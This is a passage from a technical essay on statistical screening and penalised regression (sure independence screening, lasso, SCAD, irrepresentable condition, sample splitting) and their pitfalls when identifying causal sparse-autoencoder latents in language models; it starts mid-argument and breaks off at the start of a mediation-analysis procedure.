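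Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions and four stated none. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness (how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour) as support for a causal claim without explaining what would justify that. One person coded the ten papers, which were selected deliberately, so the counts don't estimate how common the practice is. A follow-up with 30 papers and two coders also found no such section, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which were unlikely to reveal one. The coders agreed on whether a paper disclosed any assumptions in only 57% of cases.

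The case for disclosing assumptions depends little on these counts, because the assumptions determine what a result means. A paper that selects latents by regression and then calls them causal assumes that the candidates include the features the model uses, that the output is close to linear over the range of the edit, and that the prompts vary the candidates separately. In the example of the two coordinates that always agree, only the third assumption fails, and the probe's answer is completely wrong.

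## The sure-screening guarantee and the conditions behind it

Scoring candidates one at a time is the way to shorten a long list with the least computation. Researchers in genetics and other fields were already doing this widely when *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space* (Fan and Lv, 2008) established conditions under which it is safe. The theory covers the regression set, so "causal feature" in this section means a member of that set.

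### Sure independence screening

Fan and Lv's method has three steps:

1. Rescale every candidate to have mean zero and variance one across the $n$ prompts.
2. For each candidate, multiply its value by the outcome on every prompt and add up the products. The total is proportional to the candidate's sample marginal correlation.
3. Sort the candidates by the absolute value of this total and keep the top $d$.

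Fan and Lv suggest setting $d$ to $n-1$ or $n/\log n$, which for 200 prompts means keeping 199 or 37 candidates. Scoring 425,984 candidates on 200 prompts takes about 85 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in under a second.

Comparing each latent's average activation on two kinds of prompt is also a version of this screen. If the outcome has two equally common values, ranking candidates by marginal correlation is the same as ranking them by the two-sample t-statistic.

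The screen is also a limiting case of ridge regression, which fits all the candidates jointly and adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the rescaled ridge coefficients approach the totals from step 2. A larger $\lambda$ makes the estimates less noisy but adjusts them less for the correlations between candidates, and the screen doesn't adjust for those correlations at all.

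Let $\hat S_d$ be the set of candidates that the screen keeps. The screen has the sure screening property if

$$P(S \subset \hat S_d) \to 1 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty,$$

where $S$ is the true set.

### The theorem

Fan and Lv prove that the screen has this property under four conditions. In these conditions, $\Sigma$ is the matrix of correlations between candidates, $\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma)$ is its largest eigenvalue, and the constants $c_2, c_3, c_4 > 0$ and $\kappa, \tau \ge 0$ do not depend on $n$.

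1. **Number of candidates.** $p > n$, and $\log p = O(n^{\xi})$ for some $\xi$ between 0 and $1 - 2\kappa$. The number of candidates can therefore grow exponentially with a power of $n$.
2. **Distribution.** Once a linear transformation has removed their correlations, the candidates have a spherically symmetric distribution. The singular values of the transformed data matrix are also all of similar size, with high probability. The noise $\varepsilon$ is normal.
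3. **Signal.** The variance of $Y$ stays bounded, and every causal feature $j$ satisfies
$$|\beta_j| \ge \frac{c_2}{n^{\kappa}} \quad \text{and} \quad \left|\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, Y)}{\beta_j}\right| \ge c_3.$$
4. **Collinearity.** $\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma) \le c_4 n^{\tau}$.

If $2\kappa + \tau < 1$, there is some $\theta < 1 - 2\kappa - \tau$ such that keeping $d \approx c\,n^{1-\theta}$ candidates gives

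$$P(S \subset \hat S_d) = 1 - O\!\left(\exp\!\left(-\frac{C n^{1-2\kappa}}{\log n}\right)\right)$$

for some constant $C > 0$.

The second condition holds for normally distributed candidates, but not for sparse autoencoder latents. A typical latent is zero on most tokens and positive on the rest, so its distribution is far from symmetric. Later work relaxes this condition considerably. The third and fourth conditions matter more here because strong correlation can break them.

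### The minimum marginal signal

The first half of the third condition says that no causal feature can have too small a coefficient. The second half limits how much of its effect correlation can hide. Dividing the formula for the marginal covariance by $\beta_j$ gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, Y)}{\beta_j} = 1 + \sum_{k \neq j} \rho_{jk}\,\frac{\beta_k}{\beta_j}.$$

The ratio is above 1 when positively correlated features affect the outcome in the same direction. It is zero for a hidden feature, so the condition excludes hidden features by assumption.

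Together, the two halves mean that every causal feature has a covariance with $Y$ of at least $c_2 c_3 n^{-\kappa}$. The sampling error of a covariance is about $n^{-1/2}$, so $\kappa$ must be below one half for the signal to stand out from the noise.

A researcher can't check this condition from the sample correlations because it applies only to the members of $S$, and the researcher doesn't know which candidates those are. A candidate with a marginal correlation near zero could be irrelevant, or it could be a hidden member of $S$.

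### The largest eigenvalue

The largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is the largest variance that a weighted sum of the candidates can have when the squared weights add up to 1. It equals 1 if the candidates are uncorrelated and $p$ if they are all copies of each other. If the candidates fall into mutually uncorrelated groups, it is at most the size of the largest group. Fan and Lv expect the eigenvalue to grow slowly in many applications because real data often have roughly this structure.

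Many weak correlations can together produce a large eigenvalue. For a thousand candidates with pairwise correlations of 0.1, like the latents that share a factor in the HTML example, the largest eigenvalue is $1 + 999 \times 0.1 \approx 101$.

The eigenvalue matters because it limits how many candidates can have a high marginal correlation. In the linear model, the vector of covariances with $Y$ is $\Sigma\beta$, so

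$$\sum_{j=1}^{p} \mathrm{Cov}(X_j, Y)^2 = \beta^\top \Sigma^2 \beta \;\le\; \lambda_{\max}(\Sigma)\,\beta^\top \Sigma \beta \;\le\; \lambda_{\max}(\Sigma)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

Dividing by $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ shows that the squared marginal correlations sum to at most $\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma)$. At most $\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma)/t^2$ candidates can therefore have a marginal correlation of $t$ or more in absolute value. Suppose the weakest causal feature has a correlation of 0.2 with the outcome. If the candidates are uncorrelated, the eigenvalue is 1 and no more than 25 of them can have a correlation that large, so keeping 25 is enough. If the eigenvalue is 101, the limit rises to about 2,500.

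In their proof, Fan and Lv do the same kind of count with sample quantities and show that $d$ must grow faster than $n^{2\kappa+\tau}$. Weaker signals and stronger collinearity both raise this exponent. Once it reaches 1, the theorem no longer guarantees that a kept set smaller than $n$ contains all the causal features.

The true size of the eigenvalue is hard to estimate from data. Fan and Song (2009), in *Sure independence screening in generalized linear models with NP-dimensionality*, simulated 80 observations of 40,000 variables. When the variables were independent, the true eigenvalue was 1, but the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix had a median of 549.9. When fifteen of the variables had pairwise correlations of 0.8, the true value was about 12, but the sample median was 550.1. For 200 prompts and 425,984 independent candidates, random matrix theory predicts a sample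 value of about 2,200.

Unrelated variables can look related in small samples. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (Fan and Lv, 2009) shows that with 50 observations and 1,000 or more independent variables, a combination of five variables can closely approximate another variable.

### Misses and irrelevant candidates

Sure screening guards only against missing causal features. A screen that keeps every candidate satisfies it trivially, and a larger $d$ always makes it easier to satisfy. The guarantee is useful only if $d$ is small enough for the next step to handle.

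The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the kept candidates are causal. If the screen keeps 199 candidates, including all five causal features, the other 194 are irrelevant. The theorem therefore doesn't support reporting the candidates a screen keeps as the features behind a behaviour.

The kept set may have to be fairly large even when the candidates are uncorrelated. In one of Fan and Lv's simulations, 8 of 1,000 independent candidates were causal. With 200 observations, keeping about 50 candidates was enough to include all eight with high probability. For 18 causal features among 20,000 candidates and 800 observations, Fan and Lv put the safe number at about 500. The $n/\log n$ rule would have kept 37 and 119 candidates, respectively, so it looks too strict as a general default.

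### Binary outcomes and a fixed threshold

Fan and Song extend screening to generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether the model answered correctly, and Poisson regression for counts. The screen fits a separate regression for each candidate, using only that candidate and an intercept, and keeps every candidate whose coefficient is at least some threshold in absolute value.

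They prove that a candidate's marginal coefficient is zero exactly when its covariance with $Y$ is zero. Sure screening in these models therefore also requires correlation with $Y$, and switching from linear to logistic regression does not help recover a causal feature that is uncorrelated with $Y$.

The extension replaces the symmetry condition with a requirement that very large values be rare, which is more plausible for latents, but it permits fewer candidates. In a linear model with normally distributed candidates, Fan and Lv allow $\log p$ to grow almost as fast as $n^{1-2\kappa}$, while Fan and Song's general result allows only about $n^{(1-2\kappa)/4}$.

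Fan and Song's theorems also separate two effects of correlation that the original result combines. If every causal feature has a covariance with $Y$ of at least a constant times $n^{-\kappa}$, and the threshold is a small enough multiple of $n^{-\kappa}$, then all the causal features survive with high probability, whatever the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma)$ is. The eigenvalue affects how many other candidates survive, because the size of the kept set is at most of order $n^{2\kappa}\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma)$.

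So with a fixed threshold, strong correlation fills the kept set with proxies without pushing out causal features that have enough marginal signal. With a fixed $d$, the proxies take up places needed for the causal features. In one of Fan and Song's simulations, with 2,000 candidates and 600 observations, 50 of the candidates were proxies built from six causal features. The screen typically had to keep 56 candidates to include all six causal features, which equals the number of causal features and proxies combined.

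### Equal correlation

The effect of correlation is easiest to calculate when every pair of candidates has the same correlation $r$. The largest eigenvalue is then

$$\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma) = 1 + (p-1)r.$$

For an autoencoder with 16,384 latents and $r = 0.3$, the largest eigenvalue is about 4,916. The bound then allows 19,664 candidates to have a marginal correlation of at least 0.5, which is more than there are, so it is useless. The theorem also doesn't apply for any fixed $r > 0$ as $n$ grows. Because $p$ exceeds $n$, the eigenvalue is at least $rn$, so $\tau$ must be at least 1, but the theorem requires $2\kappa + \tau < 1$.

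But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, and the screen can work without them. Let $T$ be the sum of all the true coefficients. Under equal correlation, every candidate's covariance with the outcome is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, Y) = (1-r)\beta_j + rT.$$

Every irrelevant candidate has the same covariance, $rT$. A causal feature whose coefficient has the same sign as $T$ always has a larger covariance in absolute value, so if all the causal coefficients have the same sign, the population ranking is correct for any $r$ below 1.

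For example, suppose there are five causal features with coefficients of 1, and $r = 0.9$. Each causal feature's covariance with $Y$ is $0.1 + 4.5 = 4.6$, and each proxy's is 4.5. The causal features rank higher, but the gap is only $1 - r = 0.1$, so sampling noise can easily reverse the order.

How often this happens depends on the number of prompts. Suppose there are 16,384 jointly normal candidates and the noise in $Y$ has variance 1. With 200 prompts, a normal approximation to the sample correlations implies that about 330 proxies outrank a given causal feature on average, and that feature misses the top 199 roughly 30% of the time. With 500 prompts, the average falls to about 10 proxies, and with 1,000 it is close to zero, so more data solves the problem in this example.

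Fan and Lv's simulations show the same pattern. They used 1,000 candidates, three of which had coefficients of 5, and kept $n-1$ of them. The table gives the share of 200 simulated datasets in which all three causal features survived:

| Observations | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.5% | 14.5% | 8.5% |
| 50 | 99% | 87% | 86% |
| 70 | 100% | 97% | 97% |

At $r = 0.9$ the largest eigenvalue is about 900, yet 70 observations are nearly always enough. But the noise was very small relative to the signal, so these figures are probably optimistic for activations.

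Ahmed and Bajwa (2017), in *ExSIS*, give a different sufficient condition, which applies to any data matrix and comes with an explicit value of $d$. It limits the total correlation-weighted effect that the causal features can have on the score of any other candidate. For five equal effects, equal correlation and no noise, their formula reduces to

$$d \ge \frac{5}{1 - 10r}.$$

The guarantee requires keeping 5 candidates at $r = 0$, 10 at $r = 0.05$ and 50 at $r = 0.09$, and it does not apply from $r = 0.1$ upwards. In this noiseless case, keeping five is enough at any $r$ below 1. An explicit guarantee can therefore require far more candidates than the screen needs, and it stops applying at correlations that many researchers would consider negligible.

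Correlation can even help the screen. Fan and Song simulated a logistic regression with 40,000 candidates, of which twelve were causal with coefficients of 1 or 1.3. With no correlation and 500 observations, the screen typically had to keep about 300 candidates to include all twelve. When the causal features and three others had pairwise correlations of 0.4, it had to keep only 14, with 300 observations. The causal features raised each other's marginal signals, and only three proxies gained signal from them.

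The benefit depends on the signs of the effects. Another simulation used a linear model with 2,000 candidates and six causal coefficients that alternated between 3 and −3. With 100 observations, the typical size needed rose from 15 to 143 as the average correlation among the first 50 candidates rose from 0 to 0.4. At an average correlation of 0.8, it was 360 even with 200 observations. The formula for equal correlation roughly explains this increase. Because the coefficients sum to zero, each causal feature's covariance is $3(1-r)$ in absolute value, which falls from 3 to 0.6 as $r$ rises from 0 to 0.8.

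### Hidden features

When the effects have different signs, the population ranking itself can be wrong. Barut, Fan and Verhasselt (2012), in *Conditional Sure Independence Screening*, give an example with 2,000 candidates that all have pairwise correlations of 0.5. Six are causal, with coefficients 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and −7.5. These sum to 7.5, so the covariances are as follows:

| Candidates | Coefficient | Covariance with the outcome |
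|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | $0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 7.5 = 5.25$ |
| 6 | −7.5 | $0.5 \times (-7.5) + 0.5 \times 7.5 = 0$ |
| 7 to 2,000 | 0 | $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 7.5 = 3.75$ |

The candidate with the largest effect ranks last, behind 1,994 candidates that have no effect. A larger sample makes this worse because it brings the sample covariances closer to these values. The only way to be sure of keeping the sixth candidate is to keep every candidate.

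The ranking doesn't depend on an exact cancellation, which would be a remarkable coincidence. For any sixth coefficient $b$ between −10 and 0, the sixth candidate's covariance is still smaller in absolute value than every proxy's. When $b = -9$, for example, the absolute covariance is 1.5 for the sixth candidate and 3 for each proxy. The condition on the minimum marginal signal can hold in such a case, since the covariance isn't zero, but the screen still ranks a strong causal feature last.

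More generally, under equal correlation a causal feature whose coefficient has the opposite sign to $T$ outranks the proxies only if

$$|\beta_j| > \frac{2r}{1-r}\,|T|.$$

The factor on the right is 0.86 for $r = 0.3$, 2 for $r = 0.5$ and 18 for $r = 0.9$. In a language model, the features most at risk would be those that lower the right answer's score and fire on the same prompts as many features that raise it.

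Fan and Lv tested a similar case, with three causal features whose coefficients were 5 and a fourth whose covariance with the outcome was exactly zero. With 1,000 candidates, the screen didn't keep all four in any of 200 datasets, whether there were 20, 50 or 70 observations. With 100 candidates and 70 observations, it kept all four 74% of the time, but it was keeping 69 of the 100 candidates, so it would often have kept the fourth feature by chance.

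Using a more flexible score than correlation doesn't solve the problem. *High-dimensional Variable Screening via Conditional Martingale Difference Divergence* (2022) includes a six-feature simulation with a marginal score that can also detect nonlinear relationships. That score missed the sixth feature in every case and found the other five less often as the correlation rose from 0.5 to 0.9. If the candidates and the outcome are jointly normal, a covariance of zero means that the hidden feature is independent of the outcome, so no score computed from one candidate at a time can distinguish it from noise.

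A causal feature can also rank below irrelevant ones without any cancellation. In a second example from Barut and colleagues, candidate 1 has a coefficient of 10, candidate 2,000 has a coefficient of 1, and the other 1,998 candidates are irrelevant. The first 1,999 candidates all have pairwise correlations of 0.9, and candidate 2,000 is independent of them. The covariance with the outcome is 10 for candidate 1, 9 for each irrelevant candidate and 1 for candidate 2,000.

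Each causal feature has exactly the marginal signal its coefficient implies, so only the eigenvalue condition fails. The weaker feature still ranks last because all the proxies of the stronger one rank above it. Barut and colleagues use both examples to argue for conditional screening, which scores each candidate after accounting for features already known to matter.

### The set that a guarantee covers

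Newer screens drop many of the original assumptions, but most still need a marginal signal. *Model-free Feature Screening via Revised Chatterjee's Rank Correlation* (2026) uses a rank-based score for survival data and still assumes a minimum marginal signal for every important variable. Other papers build the requirement into the definition of the target set. *Ball-Codifference Screening for Heavy-Tailed Predictors* (2026) defines a predictor as active if the distribution of the outcome changes with that predictor's value when all other predictors are ignored. A hidden feature that is marginally independent of the outcome isn't active in this sense, so a screen can miss it and still have the sure screening property.

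Dedecker, Taupin and Tocquet (2025), in *A model-free Screening procedure*, take the second approach in its simplest form. Their target is

$$\mathcal{M}^* = \{\,j : \mathrm{Cov}(X_j, Y) \neq 0\,\},$$

the set of candidates that are correlated with the outcome. They regress $Y$ on each candidate separately, divide the slope by a standard error that remains valid when the noise depends on the candidate, and keep the candidate if the result is large enough in absolute value. The cut-off comes from a false positive rate $q$ that the researcher chooses in advance.

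The screen keeps all of $\mathcal{M}^*$ with probability tending to one, and the expected share of uncorrelated candidates it keeps tends to $q$. The proofs don't assume a linear model, normal data or a limit on how correlated the candidates are. They mainly require the variables to have enough finite moments (six for the first result, and twelve for the best rate in the second).

These are improvements for finding which latents are correlated with a behaviour, and the assumptions are much easier to defend for activations than Fan and Lv's are. But the false positive rate is a share of the uncorrelated candidates, not of the kept ones. If none of 425,984 latents were correlated with the outcome, a screen with $q = 0.05$ would still keep about 21,000 of them. The bound on the probability of a miss also grows in proportion to the size of $\mathcal{M}^*$, which strong correlation can make very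 large.

The main limitation for finding causal features is that the target set $\mathcal{M}^*$ can include proxies and omit causal features. In the example with six causal features and 2,000 candidates, $\mathcal{M}^*$ contains the first five causal features and all 1,994 proxies. A perfect screen would therefore remove only the sixth causal feature, which has the largest effect. With $q = 0.05$ and a large sample, the sixth feature survives about 5% of the time, and each survival counts as a false positive because the feature is outside $\mathcal{M}^*$.

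## Screening followed by penalised regression

A screen that keeps 199 of 425,984 latents still leaves far more than a researcher would want to report. In the paper that introduced the screen, Fan and Lv proposed shortening the list with a penalised regression on the variables that remained.

### Three penalties

The lasso chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(Y_i - \sum_j \beta_j X_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j| .$$

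The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty per unit of absolute coefficient size. At $\lambda = 0$ the lasso is ordinary least squares, and at a large enough $\lambda$ every coefficient is zero. If the candidates are uncorrelated in the sample, the lasso moves each least-squares estimate towards zero by $\lambda$, and sets it to zero if it was smaller than $\lambda$ in absolute value.

Large coefficients are therefore too small by about $\lambda$. In their 2009 review, Fan and Lv use this to explain why the lasso tends to select many irrelevant candidates. Researchers usually choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which compares prediction errors on held-out data. Shrinking the large coefficients hurts prediction, so cross-validation favours a small $\lambda$, which leaves irrelevant candidates in the model.

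Two other penalties avoid the shrinkage by charging less for coefficients that are already large. They are the smoothly clipped absolute deviation penalty (SCAD) and the minimax concave penalty (MCP). The marginal price of a coefficient of size $t$ is

$$p'_{\text{SCAD}}(t) = \begin{cases} \lambda & \text{if } t \le \lambda \\[4pt] \dfrac{(a\lambda - t)_+}{a-1} & \text{if } t > \lambda \end{cases} \qquad\qquad p'_{\text{MCP}}(t) = \frac{(a\lambda - t)_+}{a},$$

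where $(\cdot)_+$ turns negative values into zero. Both prices start at $\lambda$ and reach zero at $a\lambda$. SCAD charges the full price up to $\lambda$, while the MCP price starts falling at once. With $\lambda = 1$ and uncorrelated candidates, the penalties have these effects:

| Least-squares estimate | Lasso | SCAD ($a = 3.7$) | MCP ($a = 3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
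| 3 | 2 | 2.59 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

However, these penalties make the function to minimise non-convex, so an algorithm can stop at a solution that is only locally best. A common way to fit them is to run a sequence of lassos, in which each candidate's penalty weight depends on its coefficient in the previous round. If all coefficients start at zero, the first round is an ordinary lasso.

### The irrepresentable condition

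When the candidates are correlated, the lasso can select a proxy however much data there is. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when this happens. Take an irrelevant candidate $j$ and regress it on all the causal features, meaning here the members of the true set $S$. Let $\gamma_{jk}$ be the resulting coefficients. The irrepresentable condition is that, for some $\eta > 0$ and every irrelevant candidate $j$,

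$$\Big|\sum_{k \in S} \gamma_{jk}\,\operatorname{sign}(\beta_k)\Big| \le 1 - \eta .$$

For a fixed number of candidates, Zhao and Yu prove that if the condition holds, the lasso with a suitable $\lambda$ selects the right set and signs with probability tending to one as the sample grows. If the sum is above 1 for any irrelevant candidate, the lasso does not select reliably, even with the best $\lambda$ chosen for each dataset in hindsight. When the number of candidates grows with the sample, they prove only that the condition is sufficient.

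The condition allows a proxy of a single causal feature. If a latent has a correlation of 0.99 with one causal feature and none with the others, its sum is 0.99, and the lasso will eventually drop it. A near-copy at the next layer therefore does not violate the condition by itself, though with a margin $\eta$ of 0.01 the lasso may need a very large number of prompts to remove it.

The condition is much stricter about proxies that overlap with several causal features. Suppose nine uncorrelated causal features all have positive coefficients, and an irrelevant latent has a correlation of 0.12 with each. The causal features together explain only 13% of this latent's variance, but its sum is $9 \times 0.12 = 1.08$, so the condition fails. A general latent that fires a little more often whenever any of several specific latents fires could easily have correlations like these. If some of the causal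 features had negative coefficients, the terms in the sum would partly cancel and the condition would hold. Like the minimum marginal signal, this condition can't be checked directly, because it depends on the unknown set $S$ and on the signs of the effects.

The irrepresentable condition can hold even when the screen fails. In the earlier example, with pairwise correlations of 0.5, five causal coefficients of 3 and one of −7.5, the screen ranks the causal feature with the negative coefficient last. The irrepresentable sum for every proxy is $0.5 \times 4/3.5 = 0.57$, which is below the limit of 1, so with enough data a lasso on the full list would find all six causal features.

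However, "enough data" may be a lot. In Fan and Lv's similar example with four causal features, one of them hidden, the sum is 0.71. With 1,000 candidates and at most 70 observations, the lasso still missed at least one causal feature in all 200 datasets. With 100 candidates and 70 observations, it kept all four in 91.5% of datasets, while the screen did so in 74%.

### One example through both steps

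The penalised regression can remove irrelevant candidates that the screen let through, but it can't restore a causal feature that the screen dropped, because it is fitted only to the candidates that passed.

Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $e$ be independent with variance 1. The outcome is $Y = 2x_1 + 3x_2 + \text{noise}$, and the third candidate is a proxy,

$$x_3 = \tfrac{2}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}e,$$

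which also has variance 1. Its covariance with the outcome is $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 3 = 3.33$, compared with 2 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$. A screen that keeps two candidates keeps $x_3$ and $x_2$.

The least-squares coefficients on the survivors solve

$$b_2 + \tfrac{2}{3}b_3 = 3, \qquad \tfrac{2}{3}b_2 + b_3 = \tfrac{10}{3},$$

which gives $b_2 = 1.4$ and $b_3 = 2.4$. The proxy gets the larger coefficient although its true coefficient is zero. This is omitted-variable bias. The best linear prediction of the missing $x_1$ from the survivors is $-0.8x_2 + 1.2x_3$, and its coefficient of 2 gets distributed in those proportions, which takes 1.6 away from $x_2$ and adds 2.4 to $x_3$.

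More prompts only bring the estimates closer to 1.4 and 2.4. A check on prediction would not raise much suspicion either, because $x_2$ and $x_3$ explain 94% as much variance as $x_1$ and $x_2$. But if the network computes $Y$ from $x_1$ and $x_2$ alone, changing $x_3$ has no effect on $Y$.

Keeping all three candidates does not rescue the lasso. The irrepresentable sum for $x_3$ is $\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{4}{3}$, which is above 1. In a very large sample, for any $\lambda$ between 0 and $\tfrac{2}{3}$, the lasso's coefficients are

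$$\hat\beta_1 = 2 - 3\lambda, \qquad \hat\beta_2 = 3 - 3\lambda, \qquad \hat\beta_3 = 3\lambda .$$

The proxy is in the model at every such penalty. At larger penalties the result is worse, because $x_1$ drops out and the proxy stays. The penalty favours the proxy because one unit of $x_3$ can replace two thirds of a unit each of $x_1$ and $x_2$. This swap adds 1 to the penalty and removes $\tfrac{4}{3}$, and for a small enough swap, the net reduction outweighs the slightly worse fit.

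With SCAD, the swap saves nothing, because the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are already large enough to be free. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the first round gives the lasso's answer of 1.7, 2.7 and 0.3. In the next round, only $x_3$ still has a price, and the solution is exactly 2, 3 and 0. The large-sample results for $\lambda = 0.1$ are:

| Procedure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True coefficients | 2 | 3 | 0 |
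| Lasso on all three | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| SCAD on all three | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Screen to two, then lasso | dropped | 1.34 | 2.34 |
| Screen to two, then SCAD | dropped | 1.4 | 2.4 |

A better penalty therefore solves the problem only if $x_1$ survives the screen. If the screen drops $x_1$, SCAD keeps both remaining features, which is correct for that candidate set because both have nonzero coefficients when $x_1$ is missing.

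### Does the lasso improve on the screen?

A researcher could also skip the regression and report every candidate whose marginal correlation with the outcome is above a threshold. This method is called marginal regression, and Genovese, Jin and Wasserman (2009) compare it with the lasso in *Revisiting Marginal Regression*. Without noise, marginal regression selects the right set exactly when every causal feature has a larger absolute covariance with the outcome than every irrelevant candidate does, which they call the faithfulness condition.

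Marginal regression and the lasso can each succeed where the other fails. In one of their examples, two causal features have coefficients of 2 and 1 and a correlation of −0.75, so their covariances with the outcome are 1.25 and −0.5. If a proxy has correlations of 0 and 0.4 with the two features, its covariance with the outcome is 0.4. Marginal regression excludes it because 0.4 is smaller in magnitude than −0.5, but the lasso doesn't exclude it because its irrepresentable sum is 1.6, which is above the limit of 1. If the correlations are instead 0.6 and −0.6, the proxy's covariance is 0.6 and marginal regression fails, but the irrepresentable sum is zero and the lasso succeeds.

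The lasso has an advantage over marginal regression because its condition on proxies depends only on the signs of the true coefficients, not on their sizes. Genovese and colleagues prove that whenever the causal features are correlated with each other, some set of arbitrarily large coefficients gives at least one causal feature zero covariance with the outcome, so marginal regression can miss it.

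Marginal regression handles causal features that are nearly copies of each other better than the lasso does. The lasso's guarantee requires that no causal feature be an exact combination of the others, and the guarantee weakens as the features get close to that condition. Marginal regression has no such requirement and can keep both copies. It also takes far less computation, on the order of $np$ operations compared with $p^3 + np^2$ for a standard lasso algorithm. In the simulations by Genovese and colleagues, the two methods performed comparably over a range of settings.

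The most important result for the two-step procedure is that the screen and the lasso can fail under the same condition. Suppose all the causal coefficients are equal and every causal feature has the same total correlation with the other causal features. The ratio of a proxy's covariance with the outcome to a causal feature's then equals the proxy's irrepresentable sum, so a proxy outranks the causal features in the screen exactly when the lasso would also fail to exclude it. In this case, passing both steps is much weaker evidence that a feature is causal than passing two independent tests would be.

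### What the screen leaves for the regression

Features that pass a screen tend to be more correlated with one another than the original candidates were, because the screen selects them for their correlation with the same outcome. Suppose 1,000 candidates form 50 uncorrelated groups of 20, with correlations of 0.8 inside each group, and three of the groups contain one causal feature each. The average correlation between two candidates is 0.015. With enough data, a screen that keeps 60 features will keep exactly those three groups, and the average correlation between two of the remaining features will be 0.26.

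Screening can make the irrepresentable condition easier to satisfy but not harder, provided that all the causal features survive, because the condition applies to each irrelevant candidate separately. But screening mostly removes candidates that the lasso would have excluded easily, and leaves the difficult ones.

Fan and Lv tested the full procedure on simulated data. They compared the lasso alone with a screen followed by SCAD and a screen followed by the Dantzig selector, a close relative of the lasso. The table gives the median number of candidates selected, with the median error in the coefficient vector in brackets:

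| Candidates | Observations | Causal features | Lasso alone | Screen, then Dantzig | Screen, then SCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent | 200 | 8 | 62.5 (0.90) | 37 (0.80) | 15 (0.37) |
| 20,000 independent | 800 | 18 | not run | 119 (0.73) | 37 (0.29) |
| 1,000 correlated | 200 | 5 | 91 (1.26) | 56 (0.73) | 21 (0.33) |
| 1,000 correlated | 200 | 8 | 74 (1.26) | 56 (1.01) | 18 (0.46) |
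| 20,000 correlated | 800 | 14 | not run | 119 (0.99) | 36 (0.37) |

Screening followed by SCAD was the most accurate method in every setting and rarely missed a causal feature. The smallest causal coefficient was always more than twice the median error, so in at least half of the datasets the method cannot have missed any. But it selected two to four times as many candidates as there were causal features, so about half or more of its selections were irrelevant.

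The Dantzig selector typically removed none of the candidates that the screen kept. Its median model size equalled the number of those candidates in all five settings. This may be a numerical artefact, since some algorithms leave tiny nonzero coefficients where the exact solution is zero.

The "correlated" simulations are a mild test of the effects of correlation. Apart from correlations among the causal features, each causal feature had one strong proxy, made by adding independent noise to a copy of it. The other candidates were almost unrelated to that causal feature. The irrepresentable sum for such a proxy is below 1, so these simulations contain no feature like $x_3$, which combines two causal features.

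### Selection and inference on the same data

A researcher who uses the same prompts to choose the cut-off, the penalty and the final features, and then to test those features, will get misleading results even if no candidate matters. With 200 prompts and 425,984 independent candidates unrelated to the outcome, the 37 candidates with the largest sample correlations will all have absolute correlations above about 0.27. The average of these 37, with the signs of the negatively correlated ones reversed, explains roughly three quarters of the variance in the outcome on those prompts.

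Cross-validation does not reveal the problem if it starts after the screen, because the screen has already used the outcomes of the held-out prompts. The average therefore predicts those outcomes about as well as it predicts the training outcomes. The remedy is to repeat the screen inside every fold, using only that fold's training prompts.

Ordinary p-values fail for the same reason. Each of the 37 candidates, when tested alone, has a p-value below about 0.0001. That would be strong evidence for a single candidate chosen in advance, but among 425,984 irrelevant candidates we expect about 40 p-values this small.

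Sample splitting gives valid tests by using separate data for each task. *High-dimensional variable selection* (2007) describes a procedure with three equal parts:

1. On one part, run the lasso (or another selection method) for each value of $\lambda$ and record the selected set.
2. On another part, choose the $\lambda$ whose selected set predicts best.
3. On the remaining part, fit ordinary least squares to the chosen set and keep the candidates with large enough t-statistics.

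The t-statistic threshold only has to correct for the number of candidates still in the model. A 5% chance of any false positive corresponds to a threshold of about 3.2 with 37 candidates, compared with 5.3 with all 425,984.

However, each part has only a third of the prompts, so the standard errors in the final test are about 1.7 times as large as with all the data, which cancels the gain from the lower threshold. Splitting 600 prompts into three parts also leaves only 200 for the screen. In the earlier example of five equal effects and pairwise correlations of 0.9, a screen on 200 prompts missed a given causal feature about 30% of the time, while one on 500 or more would rarely have missed it.

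Splitting also doesn't recover a feature that the screen has dropped. *High-dimensional variable selection* notes that any method that starts from marginal regressions needs some form of faithfulness. In the three-feature example, a test of $x_3$ on fresh prompts would correctly show that its coefficient in the regression with $x_2$ is nonzero.

### Mediation analysis

High-dimensional mediation analysis uses the same two steps to answer an explicitly causal question. An exposure $A$, such as smoking, may affect an outcome $Y$, such as a disease, through thousands of possible intermediate variables, such as the activity of genes. The standard model has one equation for each candidate mediator $M_j$ and one for the outcome:

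$$M_j = \alpha_j A + u_j, \qquad Y = \sum_{j=1}^{p} \beta_j M_j + \gamma A + \varepsilon .$$

Mediator $j$ contributes $\alpha_j\beta_j$ to the effect of $A$ on $Y$, so it is active only if both coefficients are nonzero. In a language model, the exposure $A$ could be a change of name in the prompt, the mediators could be latents, and the outcome $Y$ could be the logit difference.

The best-known procedure is HIMA, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2016. Osarfo, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *CHIMA*, describe it as three steps:

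1. Shorten the list with sure independence screening.
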